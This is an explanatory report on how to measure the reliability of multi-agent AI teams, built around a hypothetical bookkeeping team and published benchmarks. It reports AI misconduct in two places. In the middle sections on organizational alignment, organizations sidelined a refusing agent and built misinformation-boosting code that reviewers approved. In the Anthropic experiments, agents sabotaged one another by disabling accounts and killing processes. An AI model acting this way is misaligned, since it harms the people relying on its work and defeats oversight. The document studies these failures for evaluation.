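# Measuring the reliability of multi-agent AI organizations before delegating real work to them

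## What it means for an AI organization to be reliable

An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a spreadsheet program, a mail client or a database, in repeated steps towards a goal. An AI organization is a group of agents that hold different roles, communicate with each other and work towards a common goal. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) set these three conditions in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* and built two such organizations, a consultancy whose members emailed each other and a software team whose members worked through a ticketing system. Companies already use groups of agents in research, software engineering, data analysis and customer service, because agents that divide a job can specialise and work in parallel.

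Anyone considering delegating real work to a multi-agent AI organization has to decide based on evidence gathered beforehand, so they need to know which measurements would justify trusting it with that work.

### A team of five that keeps the books

Take a small firm with about 300 transactions a month that wants an AI organization to keep its accounts for a year. The team has five agents:

- The manager splits each month's work into tasks, assigns them and decides when the month is closed.
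- The researcher collects invoices, bank statements, contracts and tax rules.
- The analyst classifies the transactions, posts them to the ledger and reconciles the ledger with the bank.
- The writer drafts the monthly statements for the owner.
- The reviewer checks entries before they become final, and can send them back.

The firm is invented, but the division of labour is realistic. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists agents for the monthly close, including one that calculates accruals (this month's costs that are billed later) and one that reviews ledger balances. *AccountAgent* (2026) describes an accounting platform whose access rules stop any single role from both recording and approving a transaction. Separating these duties is an old bookkeeping principle, and it is why the team has a separate reviewer.

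The five agents also need a memory that outlasts a conversation. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), a simulated finance chief loses its conversation history every month and keeps only what it wrote in a notepad. The five latest notes appear automatically, and the agent has to search for anything older. The bookkeeping team has a similar shared memory of notes and files that all five agents can read and change. If the analyst mistakenly writes in January that a supplier's repair invoices are for equipment, the note is still there in June, and the other four agents may have used it.

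A handoff is when one agent passes work to another, as when the analyst sends a finished reconciliation to the writer. The work passed on consists mostly of claims. A claim is a single statement by an agent that can be checked as true or false, such as "invoice 1187 is for $2,340", "the ledger agrees with the bank" or "nothing needs correcting". The reviewer's approval is also a claim. Ground truth is what is actually true, as established by a source that does not depend on the agents being tested, such as the bank's record, the signed contract or an outside accountant.

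*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) shows how an agent can draw a false conclusion from a true finding. The benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule) has 160 bookkeeping tasks in ten invented companies, each frozen at a month-end. In a public sample task, an agent running on Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had to reconcile a law firm's record of costs advanced for clients with its general ledger. The agent correctly reported that both balances were $0.00, but wrongly concluded that the ledger needed no dollar adjustment. The firm had recorded $23,500 of contract lawyers' fees as an expense when it should have recorded them as an asset. The agent had never opened the addendum that contained this rule. A reviewer who only compared the two balances would have approved the result.

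Establishing ground truth takes work, and the result can contain errors. Benchek and colleagues had three experts judge each of 1,687 grading decisions and took the majority vote. Raw agreement between the experts was 92.8%, so they sometimes disagreed about whether an answer met a criterion. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) used a stricter method in *τ-bench*, a benchmark of simulated customer service. They wrote each task so that the rules allow only one final state of the database, and compared the agent's result with it. A later audit still found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, and Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used only the remaining 26 in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. Sometimes no correct figure exists. *FinBalance* (2026) includes sets of company documents that deliberately contradict each other, and the right response is to report the contradiction and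 produce no balance sheet.

Delegation means giving an AI organization work whose results the firm uses without checking every one. Much of the good news about AI in accounting concerns tools that accountants use themselves. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research, based on a survey of 277 accountants and task data from 79 small and mid-sized firms, in which accountants who use AI finalise monthly statements 7.5 days faster than those who use traditional methods. Those accountants can check the AI's work before it enters the books. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working on its own. The 7.5-day gain is therefore poor evidence that a firm can delegate the work to AI.

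### Reliability needs a period, a job and conditions

Reliability is the probability of acceptable performance over a stated period, on stated work, under stated conditions. This definition adapts a classical one from systems engineering, which uses the probability of running without failure.

Rabanser and colleagues doubt that the classical definition transfers directly to AI agents, partly because an agent can reach the right outcome by an unsafe route, which makes failure ambiguous. In τ-bench, for example, an agent can break the shop's policy by processing a return without asking the customer to confirm, and still pass because the final database is correct. They add that agents encounter web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed at design time, so there is no fixed mix of work over which to compute a failure rate, and that the software, data and users around an agent change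 over time. They therefore measure behaviour directly, with twelve metrics, and call the result a working operationalization.

For agents in general the objection looks right. It is a good deal weaker for one firm's books, because the firm can write down most of what is missing:

- *Acceptable performance:* statements are ready by the tenth working day, with no uncorrected error above $500.
- *Period:* all twelve monthly closes of the year.
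- *Work:* around 300 transactions a month, of the kinds that occurred last year.
- *Conditions:* the same models, instructions, tools and permissions as in the tests, and an owner who answers questions within a day.

A reliability of 95% then means that about 95 out of 100 such years would go by with every close acceptable. The figure is nearly useless without the period. A team with a 95% chance of getting any one month right has a 0.95^12 = 54% chance of getting all twelve right, if the months are independent. To reach 95% for the year, it would need about 99.6% for each month. The conditions matter just as much. If the supplier replaces the analyst's model in June, the figure applies only to the team as it was before the change.

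The objection is still partly right, because no firm can list every unusual contract that will arrive in the next twelve months. The figure therefore holds only for years when the firm's contracts resemble the stated work.

### Capability, alignment and safety

A system is capable of a task if it can ever do it, but it may still be unreliable. Benchek and colleagues ran nine models eight times on each accounting task, and the tasks were very close to the bookkeeping team's work. Muse Spark 1.1 fully solved 21.5% of the tasks at least once, the most of any model, but no model solved more than 2.6% of them all eight times.

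Ordinary bookkeeping should be easier than these tasks, because the benchmark includes only companies whose tasks three leading models had done badly on. Scores have also risen since. *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, a page by the benchmark's maker, Mercor, gives a top score of 71.5% of grading criteria met on a revised version with 100 tasks. The top score on the 160-task version was 56.4%, but the change of tasks makes the two hard to compare. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* attributes the 71.5% score to Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But a task has about 14 criteria, and an agent can meet most of them and still leave the books wrong. Mercor concludes that the best models fully complete only a small share of tasks on the first try. The scores are also for single agents. When Benchek and colleagues tried a second set-up that let models start sub-agents, the average score changed by only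 1.2 points.

Many systems are also reliable without being very capable. For example, a script may record the same rent on the first of every month without fail but be unable to do anything else.

A model that is always right is also consistent, so the distinction between accuracy and consistency would disappear at perfect accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but say that current models are far from that point. Without perfect accuracy, two equally accurate models can fail in very different ways, as the arithmetic of repeated runs shows below.

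Alignment means pursuing the intended ends within the intended limits. Shen and colleagues gave the same model, Claude Opus 4.1, twelve tasks, once as a single agent and once as an organization. One task was to plan how a regional bank could raise its profit margins, a goal that a real lender had pursued through discriminatory lending. On average, the organizations scored higher on the business goal and lower on adherence to the developer's published rules of behaviour. On a seven-point scale of adherence, single agents scored 2.92 points higher, or 2.27 points higher after the researchers removed every case in which an agent had refused the job. The researchers chose tasks in which profit and ethics conflict, so we can infer little about ordinary work from the size of the gap. But the results do show that an organization can be more capable than a single agent and less aligned.

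A team can also be reliable and misaligned. Suppose the bookkeepers meet every deadline and make no arithmetic errors, but settle every doubtful item in whichever way makes the owner's profit look better. Whether they count as reliable depends on how the firm defined "acceptable performance". If the definition includes limits on their conduct, breaking one is a failure like any other, but the definition won't cover limits that nobody thought to write down.

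Rabanser and colleagues define safety narrowly, as how bad an agent's failures are. They imagine two file-management agents that both succeed on 80% of tasks. One sometimes puts a file in the wrong folder, while the other has permanently deleted documents from a shared drive, so only the first is safe. In one APEX-Accounting run, Claude Fable 5 mistook a programme director's report for a donor's written authorization and released a restricted balance of $15,000. The benchmark weights its criteria equally, so missing one about that release lowers the model's score no more than missing one about a small sum. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score for a related reason. An average can look fine when 99% of runs are harmless and 1% are catastrophic.

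### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

This report uses two measures throughout. **pass@1** is the average success rate when each task is tried once. **pass^k** (read "pass hat k") is the probability that k separate runs of the same task all succeed, averaged over the tasks. It equals pass@1 when k = 1. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k as a counterpart to the older pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. pass@k suits programming, where automatic tests can identify a successful attempt, but a firm that delegates its accounts has no such tests for most of its claims and files only one tax return.

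Suppose two teams each face ten bookkeeping tasks. One succeeds on each task 80% of the time. The other always succeeds on eight tasks and always fails the other two.

| Measure | Every task succeeds 80% of the time | Eight tasks always succeed, two never do |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 80% | 80% |
| pass@4 | 99.8% | 80% |
| pass^4 | 41% | 80% |
| pass^12 | 7% | 80% |

The 41% is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8. For the team with fixed failures, eight tasks contribute 1 and two contribute 0, however many runs there are. Both teams have the same pass@1, and the erratic team has the higher pass@4. Yet the firm would be much better off with the team whose failures are fixed. It could find the two tasks that fail (foreign-currency invoices and depreciation, say), give them to a person and delegate the other eight. It couldn't do this with the erratic team, which might fail at any of the ten.

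Testers don't know a task's true success rate, so they have to estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. If a task succeeds in c of n runs, the estimate is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k runs from all n. Say the team reconciles the January bank account eight times and gets it right six times. There are 70 ways to pick four of the eight runs, and 15 of them contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^4 is 15/70, or 21%. Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power would give 32%, but that method overestimates pass^4 on average.

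Measured agents fall between the two imagined teams. In τ-bench's retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded about 61% of the time in 2024 and had a pass^8 of about 25%. If every task had been equally uncertain, pass^8 would have been 2%, and if the same tasks had failed every time, it would have stayed at 61%. *CORE-Bench* (2024), which tests whether agents can reproduce the computations in published research, found a similar pattern, with 22.2% for one run and 8.9% for success in all three, where equally uncertain tasks would have given 1.1%. The models have long since been surpassed, but the results show why testers should publish the number of successful runs for each task. As *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) notes, pass^k is itself an aggregate and can hide a change in one task.

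A larger gap between pass^k and reliability as defined above is that pass^k repeats one task from a fresh start, while a year of bookkeeping is a sequence of different tasks, each starting with the ledger and shared notes as the last one left them. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) observes that τ-bench tasks take minutes and that its study did not vary their length. APEX-Accounting freezes its companies at month-end, so it cannot measure how an error affects the following month. Penrose Labs came closer by building a test on a year of a real business's finances, according to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)*. A firm that saw a pass^8 of 2.6% on work like its own could stop testing and keep its accountant. If it saw 95%, it would still not know how well the system handles February when the books contain January's mistakes.

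## What the members' scores say about the team

Most published reliability figures describe one agent working alone. A firm judging the five bookkeepers will therefore start with each member's scores and have to work out from them how reliable the five are together.

### What testers can measure on one agent

Rabanser and colleagues group their twelve metrics under four headings. Consistency is how similarly an agent behaves when it repeats a task. Robustness is how well it keeps working when a tool fails or a request is worded differently. Predictability is how well its stated confidence matches its results. Safety covers how often it breaks set limits and how bad the consequences are.

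To measure outcome consistency, they run each of T tasks several times and record p, the share of runs that succeed. The score is an average over the tasks:

C_out = (1/T) × Σ (2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Of the two imagined teams with a pass@1 of 80%, the erratic one scores 0.36 and the one that always fails the same tasks scores 1.

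Using only a few runs per task inflates the outcome consistency score. With five runs per task, the number Rabanser and colleagues used, an agent with a 50% chance on every task would average 0.2 instead of 0. The score can also fall when a model improves. If an old model never solves a task and its successor solves it half the time, consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0, even though the successor is more useful. Pass^k would rise in this case, so outcome consistency is best read alongside it.

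Fault robustness compares accuracy when some tool calls fail with accuracy under normal conditions:

R_fault = min(accuracy with faults / normal accuracy, 1)

Rabanser and colleagues triggered a fault, such as a timeout or a server error, on 20% of calls. An agent whose success rate drops from 80% to 72% under these faults scores 0.9. But in their published pseudocode, the test software retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. Only 10.5% of the faults (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) reach the agent, or about 2% of all calls. Most models scored near the maximum, perhaps partly because the test was mild.

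For predictability they use the Brier score. After each task the agent states its confidence c, between 0 and 1, and the outcome y is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

P_Brier = 1 − (1/T) × Σ (c − y)²

An agent that gets eight of ten tasks right and claims 90% confidence every time scores 0.83. Another agent, equally accurate, scores 0.98 because it claims 95% confidence on the eight tasks it gets right and 30% on the two it gets wrong. The firm could hand the second agent's low-confidence tasks to a person.

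The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations. A low-severity violation counts as 0.25 and a high-severity one as 1. An agent with low-severity violations in four of 100 tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as an agent with a high-severity violation in one of 100. Rabanser and colleagues treat safety as a hard constraint and leave it out of the overall score, which is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability, so that averaging doesn't hide rare disasters. Because even the separate safety score can hide one, a firm should also read the list of violations.

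The tests covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The tasks were the 26 sound airline tasks from τ-bench and the 165 questions of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. Accuracy rose substantially over the period, but overall reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low even in the newest models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Many models that handled failing tools did worse when the same instruction was reworded. The models' stated confidence came closer to their actual success rates, but on GAIA they got no better at telling their successes from their failures. The most common safety violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund.

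The size of the lag depends partly on how the score is built. Two of the three robustness metrics were already near their maximum, and consistency can fall as a model learns to solve harder tasks. The individual results are more informative than the overall trend, but they come from only two benchmarks, with one agent set-up each. Still, a firm can't assume that a more accurate model will be more reliable.

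### From five members to one result

Suppose each of the five bookkeepers does its part of the month's books correctly 95% of the time, and the books are right only if all five parts are. Multiplying the five rates, the month's books are right 0.95^5 = 77% of the time.

Suppose three agents each classify the same invoice, each is right 90% of the time, and the team takes the majority answer. If their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.9³ = 72.9%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 24.3%, so the majority is right about 97% of the time. The team stays at 90%, though, if the three agents always make the same mistakes.

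So a team whose members each score 95% can score only 77%, while a team whose members each score 90% can score 97%. To predict a team's score from its members' scores, we have to make assumptions about whether the members' errors coincide and how much of the work anyone checks.

| Team | Errors | Checking | Right result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five in series, 95% each | Independent | None | 77% |
| Five in series, 95% each | All in the same months | None | 95% |
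| Five in series, 95% each | Independent | Repairs four errors in five at every step | 95% |
| Three voters, 90% each | Independent | Vote on every claim | 97% |
| Three voters, 90% each | Half from a cause that hits all three | Vote on every claim | 94% |
| Three voters, 90% each | Identical | Vote on every claim | 90% |
| Three voters, 90% each | Independent | Vote on six claims in ten | 94% |

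When agents' errors coincide, a series becomes more reliable and a vote becomes less reliable. The 77% for the series is close to the worst case, because it would drop only to 75% if no two errors ever fell in the same month. Five agents doing different jobs are unlikely to fail in exactly the same months, so in practice the 77% depends on the premise that nobody repairs anything. The table also assumes that repairs never spoil correct work, which favors the checker. The vote depends on both premises, and it loses about half of its advantage if the errors are half shared or if one agent settles four claims in ten alone.

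Classical results on combining judgments assume independent errors, an assumption that is hard to defend for copies of one model. Rabanser and colleagues point out that language-model agents often share training data and fail in correlated ways. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes how alike such copies can be. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In another trial, agents sharing a system with limited capacity adopted the same tactic of flooding it with requests. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million job requests.

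These are shared choices, and shared bookkeeping errors may be less common. Anthropic expects more variety among agents with different backgrounds and different underlying models. A firm can check for shared errors by testing its agents on old invoices. If two agents each get 100 of 1,000 invoices wrong and their errors are independent, they should both be wrong on about 10. If they are both wrong on 60, a vote is much less reliable than the formula predicts. Designs that seek reliability through redundancy and consensus, such as the one in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), should come with a count of shared errors.

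Dividing the work into roles creates shared errors too. If the researcher summarises a supplier's contract wrongly, three analysts who read only the summary and then vote will agree on the wrong answer.

### The same model alone and in an organization

The calculations above treat a team as a collection of success rates, but a team may also be willing to do things that its members would refuse to do alone. Shen and colleagues tested this with five models: Claude Opus 4.1, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini. To control for role-play, they also gave the single agent in the consultancy tasks a list of the roles and asked it to simulate the discussion.

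Ten of the twelve tasks were requests to a consultancy, modelled on cases that ten US federal agencies had brought against companies. Seven models from different providers graded each proposal from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the grades. For the business score, the graders played a sceptical client and used criteria such as focus, originality, savings and speed. For the ethics score, they used eight criteria adapted from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, including discrimination, privacy and personal security. For the two software tasks, the researchers instead ran the finished programs and measured the results. For a news recommender, they measured article views and misinformation, and for a sepsis treatment policy, cost per patient and missed cases.

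The ethics gap of 2.92 points for Opus 4.1 comes from the consultancy tasks. Refusals, which scored 6.86 on average, account for about a fifth of the gap. The organizations refused less often because when one agent declined to take part, the others stopped emailing it and carried on. A test of a single member would not have revealed this.

The software team had a similar problem. In one run of the news task, an agent wrote documentation that promised to minimise misinformation, while another agent wrote code that ranked articles higher the more misleading they looked. Of the 50 articles the finished program recommended, 88% were misinformation, compared with 20% in the matching single-agent run.

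With Opus 4.5, most of the gap disappeared. On a scale from 0 to 1, the organizations' ethics penalty fell from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task. In the news task, Opus 4.5 behaved better overall, but the gap between team and single agent remained. The two OpenAI models showed no such gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in a team, and GPT-5-mini's organizations often failed to format their emails properly. A firm therefore has to test the team and model it plans to use, because there is no standard amount to subtract from a member's score.

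Shen and colleagues say that simple review steps did not close the gap, but they give no figures for those experiments. In the transcripts, reviewers in the software team tended to run the existing tests and approve the work without comparing it with their own. One agent had built a fairly balanced ranking method itself, yet approved another agent's script that maximised misinformation.

Model graders make errors, so Shen and colleagues had crowdworkers rate 74 of the proposals without knowing which system had written them. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave single agents 0.72 and organizations 0.38, while the models gave them 0.85 and 0.42. People therefore also scored single agents higher, but by a somewhat smaller margin. However, only one person rated each proposal, and the correlation between human and model scores was a moderate 0.57.

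The business rubric is a bigger worry. It rewards proposals for solving the client's problem without switching to a more ethical problem, and it favours the most aggressive timetable, so some of the trade-off between business and ethics is built into the grading. This doesn't affect the software tasks, but the researchers deliberately chose goals for those tasks that no program could fully meet at the same time. The study therefore doesn't show how often ordinary work contains such a conflict. For the bookkeepers, one might arise in a month when the owner needs a good profit figure for a bank loan.

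### Failures that need a second agent

The best-known catalogue of what goes wrong in teams is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri and colleagues introduced in 2025. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how they derived it. They took more than 200 traces, or records of runs, from seven multi-agent frameworks and applied grounded theory, a method in which researchers build their categories from the material instead of starting with a fixed list. The collection has since grown to 1,642 traces, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), with a language model doing the labelling. The taxonomy has 14 failure modes in three categories, which *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) also uses to diagnose teams:

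| Category | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification; disobeying the role specification; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Restarting the conversation; failing to ask for clarification; drifting from the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning |
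| Task verification | Stopping too early; checking incompletely or not at all; checking incorrectly |

Only two of these, withholding information and ignoring another agent's input, strictly require a second agent. *LumiMAS* (2025) describes them as failing to share critical data and disregarding peers' contributions. A single agent can drift from its task or act against its own reasoning, even though MAST lists both under misalignment between agents. Tests of individual members could in principle reveal the other twelve, but only if they recreate the situations that arise in a team. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example from a team estimating probabilities, where the later agents in a sequence gave a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

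MAST works better as a checklist than as a source of failure rates. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* puts 42% of failures in the first category, 37% in the second and 21% in the third, but *Maat* (2026) omits such frequencies because they changed in the latest revision. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that model judges given the same output and definitions can disagree about why a team failed. A label may also not identify the cause, since in *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) incorrect checking appeared in 94% of GPT-OSS-120B's failed runs but also in 50% of its successful ones. MAST is based on systems with a shared workspace, and *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) adds failure modes for agents that keep private records, such as a team never discovering what one of its members can do. MAST suits the bookkeepers fairly well because they share their files, but it fits less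 well once they have to deal with a supplier's agent.

Anthropic's experiments suggest how much less accurate a group can become when its members withhold or ignore information. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents showed which was right. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 did so about 85% of the time, and groups running on the other Claude models only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic arranged the facts to mislead, so these results don't measure how often ordinary meetings go wrong. But a similar situation arises when four bookkeepers have seen a matching balance and only the researcher has read the addendum that makes it wrong.

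In a longer experiment, swarms of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a fantasy game. The 80-agent swarms running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code but merged only a small share of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still merged their work. Assigning roles or appointing a chief executive made little difference. Every game was poor, so a firm that measured only how smoothly the agents merged their work would have overrated some of these teams.

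Anthropic also gave three copies of a model contradictory orders. Each was told to convert the same program into a different language, and none was told about the others. In runs with every model tested, agents began to sabotage one another, for example by disabling accounts and killing competing processes. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, whereas most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. No test of one agent could have produced this behaviour, because each agent was following an instruction that was reasonable on its own.

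Anthropic ran all of these tests on its own models, in situations designed to be difficult. The results still bear on a claim by Cemri and colleagues, quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent*, that better models alone will not remove all the failures in MAST. Newer models had much less trouble in several of these experiments, so the case for redesigning the organization instead of waiting for the next model is weaker than it was in 2025. But every model still had some problems, and the improvement was uneven. For example, Sonnet 5 was best at sharing code, while Mythos 5 was far ahead at pooling facts.

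### Where teams do better

A team can also achieve more than its members' scores suggest. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects, review each other's findings and submit them to a separate agent for a final decision. The team, running on Mythos Preview, found 266 vulnerabilities, while independent agents that were each assigned a section of code found 21.

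The comparison overstates the swarm's advantage, because the swarm used 27 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) against 6.5 million for the independent agents. The independent agents also had to look within the core code, while about half of the swarm's finds lay outside it. Within the core code, Anthropic judged the two methods comparable per token. But they found only 12 of the same vulnerabilities, so a user who wanted as many as possible would have gained from running both. The agents in the swarm also built tools and specialised in kinds of vulnerability without anyone assigning them to.

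Shen and colleagues also found gains from teamwork. With Opus 4.1, consultancy organizations scored 0.55 higher than single agents on the business scale from 0 to 1, although refusals by single agents and the rubric's bias inflate the figure. With Opus 4.5, the advantage was only 0.06, because the organizations scored far lower than with Opus 4.1 while single agents scored only slightly lower. A change of model can therefore remove most of an organization's advantage, so a firm should check for the advantage with the model it plans to use.

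The vulnerability search suited a team because the agents could work in parallel and one agent's miss didn't damage another's work. Some bookkeeping tasks are similar. For example, several agents can look for duplicate payments in different parts of the ledger, and a person can confirm each find in a minute. In the monthly close, the steps happen in sequence, with the writer building on the analyst's figures, and how far an error spreads depends on how the firm arranges the team. A team's success at finding duplicates would therefore be good evidence for delegating that search, but only weak evidence for delegating the close.

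## How errors spread through a team and how often they are corrected

Testers can learn how far an error spreads through a team by planting a known error and tracking where it goes, a method engineers call fault injection. In the bookkeeping team, a tester could alter one line of the researcher's contract summary so that a supplier's repair invoices appear to be for equipment. The tester would then check the ledger, the monthly statements and the reviewer's approvals for the effects.

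### Adoption, correction and corruption

Three rates describe how one stage of work, such as the analyst's posting or the reviewer's check, changes the claims that reach it:

- The **adoption rate** is the probability that an agent which receives a false claim relies on it in its own output.
- The **correction rate**, c, is the share of false claims entering the stage that the agent puts right or removes.
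- The **corruption rate**, w, is the share of true claims entering the stage that the agent makes false.

An agent can rely on a claim without repeating it. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts a false claim as adopted if the agent's output implies it or the agent's conclusion depends on it. Mentioning the claim only to reject it does not count. For example, an analyst who depreciates the repair invoices over five years has adopted the false summary that called them equipment, even if the entry never uses that word.

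The adoption and correction rates need not add up to 100%, because an agent can also ignore a false claim. Suppose the tester plants 100 false claims, one per run, and the writer relies on 30, corrects 60 and ignores 10 that are irrelevant to the month's statements. Those 10 remain in the shared files, where another agent may use them later.

To measure the rates, the tester saves the state of the ledger, notes and messages, makes two copies and plants the false claim in one of them. The same agent then does the same work many times from each copy, because its output varies from run to run even when its input stays the same. Suppose the analyst books the repairs as equipment in 130 of 200 runs with the false claim (65%) and in 6 of 200 runs without it (3%). The false claim then accounts for about 62 of the 65 percentage points.

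The tester also uses the clean copies to measure the corruption rate, since the tester knows which claims were true at the start and can count how many the agent made false. The tester scores every handoff separately because the final statement may be correct even if the analyst adopted an error, as long as the reviewer fixed it.

Measuring a low error rate precisely takes many claims. If the reviewer corrupts 2 of 100 true claims, the 95% confidence interval for its corruption rate is about 0.2% to 7%. If it corrupts 20 of 1,000, the interval narrows to 1.2% to 3.1%.

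### Why another reviewer may not help

Let e be the share of claims that are false when they enter a stage. The share afterwards is

e' = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

The first term is the false claims that the agent failed to correct, and the second is the true claims that it spoiled. Suppose 100 of 1,000 ledger entries are false, and the reviewer corrects 60% of the false entries and spoils 2% of the true ones. It leaves 40 false entries as they are and spoils 18 of the 900 correct ones, so 58 entries, or 5.8%, are now false. Further reviewers with the same rates achieve less and less:

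| Number of reviews | Starting with 10% false | Starting with 1% false |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 5.8% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 4.2% | 2.9% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 3.1% |
| 5 | 3.3% | 3.2% |

The share settles where each review spoils as many entries as it corrects. Setting e' equal to e gives ec = (1 − e)w, and solving for e gives

e = w/(c + w) = 0.02/0.62 = 3.2%

This reviewer therefore improves the books only if more than 3.2% of the entries are wrong beforehand. If 99% are already right, it introduces more errors than it corrects.

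Halving the corruption rate to 1% would lower the limit to 1.6%, while raising the correction rate from 60% to 90% would lower it only to 2.2%. A firm might reduce corruption by letting the reviewer flag entries but not edit them, although a mistaken flag could still lead the analyst to make a correct entry wrong. The firm also needs a good estimate of the corruption rate, w. The test on 100 claims gave an interval of 0.2% to 7% for w, so the limit could be anywhere from 0.4% to 10%.

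In the formula, every correction replaces a false claim with a true one. If the reviewer deleted the 60 false entries instead of replacing them, 58 of the remaining 940 entries (6.2%) would be false, and the ledger would have 60 gaps.

A more serious simplification is to treat errors that survive one review as no harder for the next reviewer to catch. Suppose instead that all reviewers catch the same 60% of errors and miss the other 40%. The first review still lowers the share of wrong entries to 5.8%. The second catches none of the 40 original errors that remain, misses 7 of the 18 new ones and introduces errors into another 19 entries, so the share rises to 6.6%. Reviewers that are copies of one model may come close to this case, because they tend to make the same mistakes. A script that compares every entry with the bank record might catch some of the errors they all miss.

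### How one false claim spreads through a network

The formula above applies to work that passes down a line. Agents in many teams also read each other's messages over several rounds. Xie and colleagues model this by following a single false claim through a network of agents. If s_i(t) is the probability that agent i has adopted the claim at round t, the probability one round later is

s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) × s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) × [1 − Π (1 − β × s_j(t))]

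The product Π runs over every agent j whose output agent i reads. β is the probability that one such agent, if it has adopted the claim, causes agent i to adopt it in that round. δ is the probability that an agent that has adopted the claim drops it.

Suppose β is 0.4 and δ is 0.1. The analyst has certainly adopted the claim, the writer has a 50% chance of having adopted it, and the reviewer has a 20% chance. The reviewer reads both the analyst's and the writer's output.

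1. The reviewer has already adopted the claim and keeps it with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18.
2. Neither colleague persuades the reviewer with probability (1 − 0.4) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.48, so at least one does with probability 0.52.
3. New adoption can only happen in the 80% of cases where the reviewer hasn't yet adopted the claim, which gives 0.8 × 0.52 = 0.416.
4. The reviewer's new probability is 0.18 + 0.416, or about 60%.

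β and δ are close relatives of the adoption and correction rates, measured per round. The model has no corruption rate, because it follows one error and ignores any new ones.

Xie and colleagues then ask when a small error will grow. While few agents have adopted the claim, the influences of several colleagues roughly add up, and the equation simplifies to

s(t+1) ≈ [(1 − δ)I + βA] × s(t)

Here s is the list of all the agents' probabilities, I is the identity matrix, and A is a table with a 1 wherever one agent reads another and a 0 elsewhere. Repeated multiplication makes the error grow if 1 − δ + βρ(A) > 1, which simplifies to **βρ(A) > δ**. The spectral radius, ρ(A), is the size of the table's largest eigenvalue and gives the long-run factor by which the number of routes through the network grows with each step. In a mesh of five agents who all read each other, every agent passes messages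 to four others, so ρ(A) is 4. In a star, where a hub exchanges messages with four workers, the number of routes quadruples every two steps, so ρ(A) is 2.

To estimate β and δ, Xie and colleagues ran networks of five agents for five rounds, 20 times each. The table gives their fitted values, with ρ(A) worked out from the networks they describe:

| Network | β | δ | ρ(A) | βρ(A) | Agents reached at the end |
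|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.67 | 0 | 2 | 1.34 | 100% |
| Mesh | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 1.48 | 98% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 92% |

These values are weak evidence about how false claims spread, because the experiment used a meaningless random codeword. An agent counted as infected if its output contained the exact codeword. β therefore measures how readily agents copy text, and the low δ is unsurprising because they had no reason to reject the codeword. The fit also uses two free parameters to match only four points. When Xie and colleagues fitted the model to logs of attacks that used false claims, the mean squared error was 0.029, or a typical error of about 17 percentage points.

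### Where the threshold fails

In the one-way chain, the arrangement closest to the monthly close, the error reached 92% of the agents, although the threshold implies that it should not grow. No agent in a chain writes back to an earlier one, so no route returns to its start and ρ(A) is zero. βρ(A) therefore can't exceed δ, however large β is.

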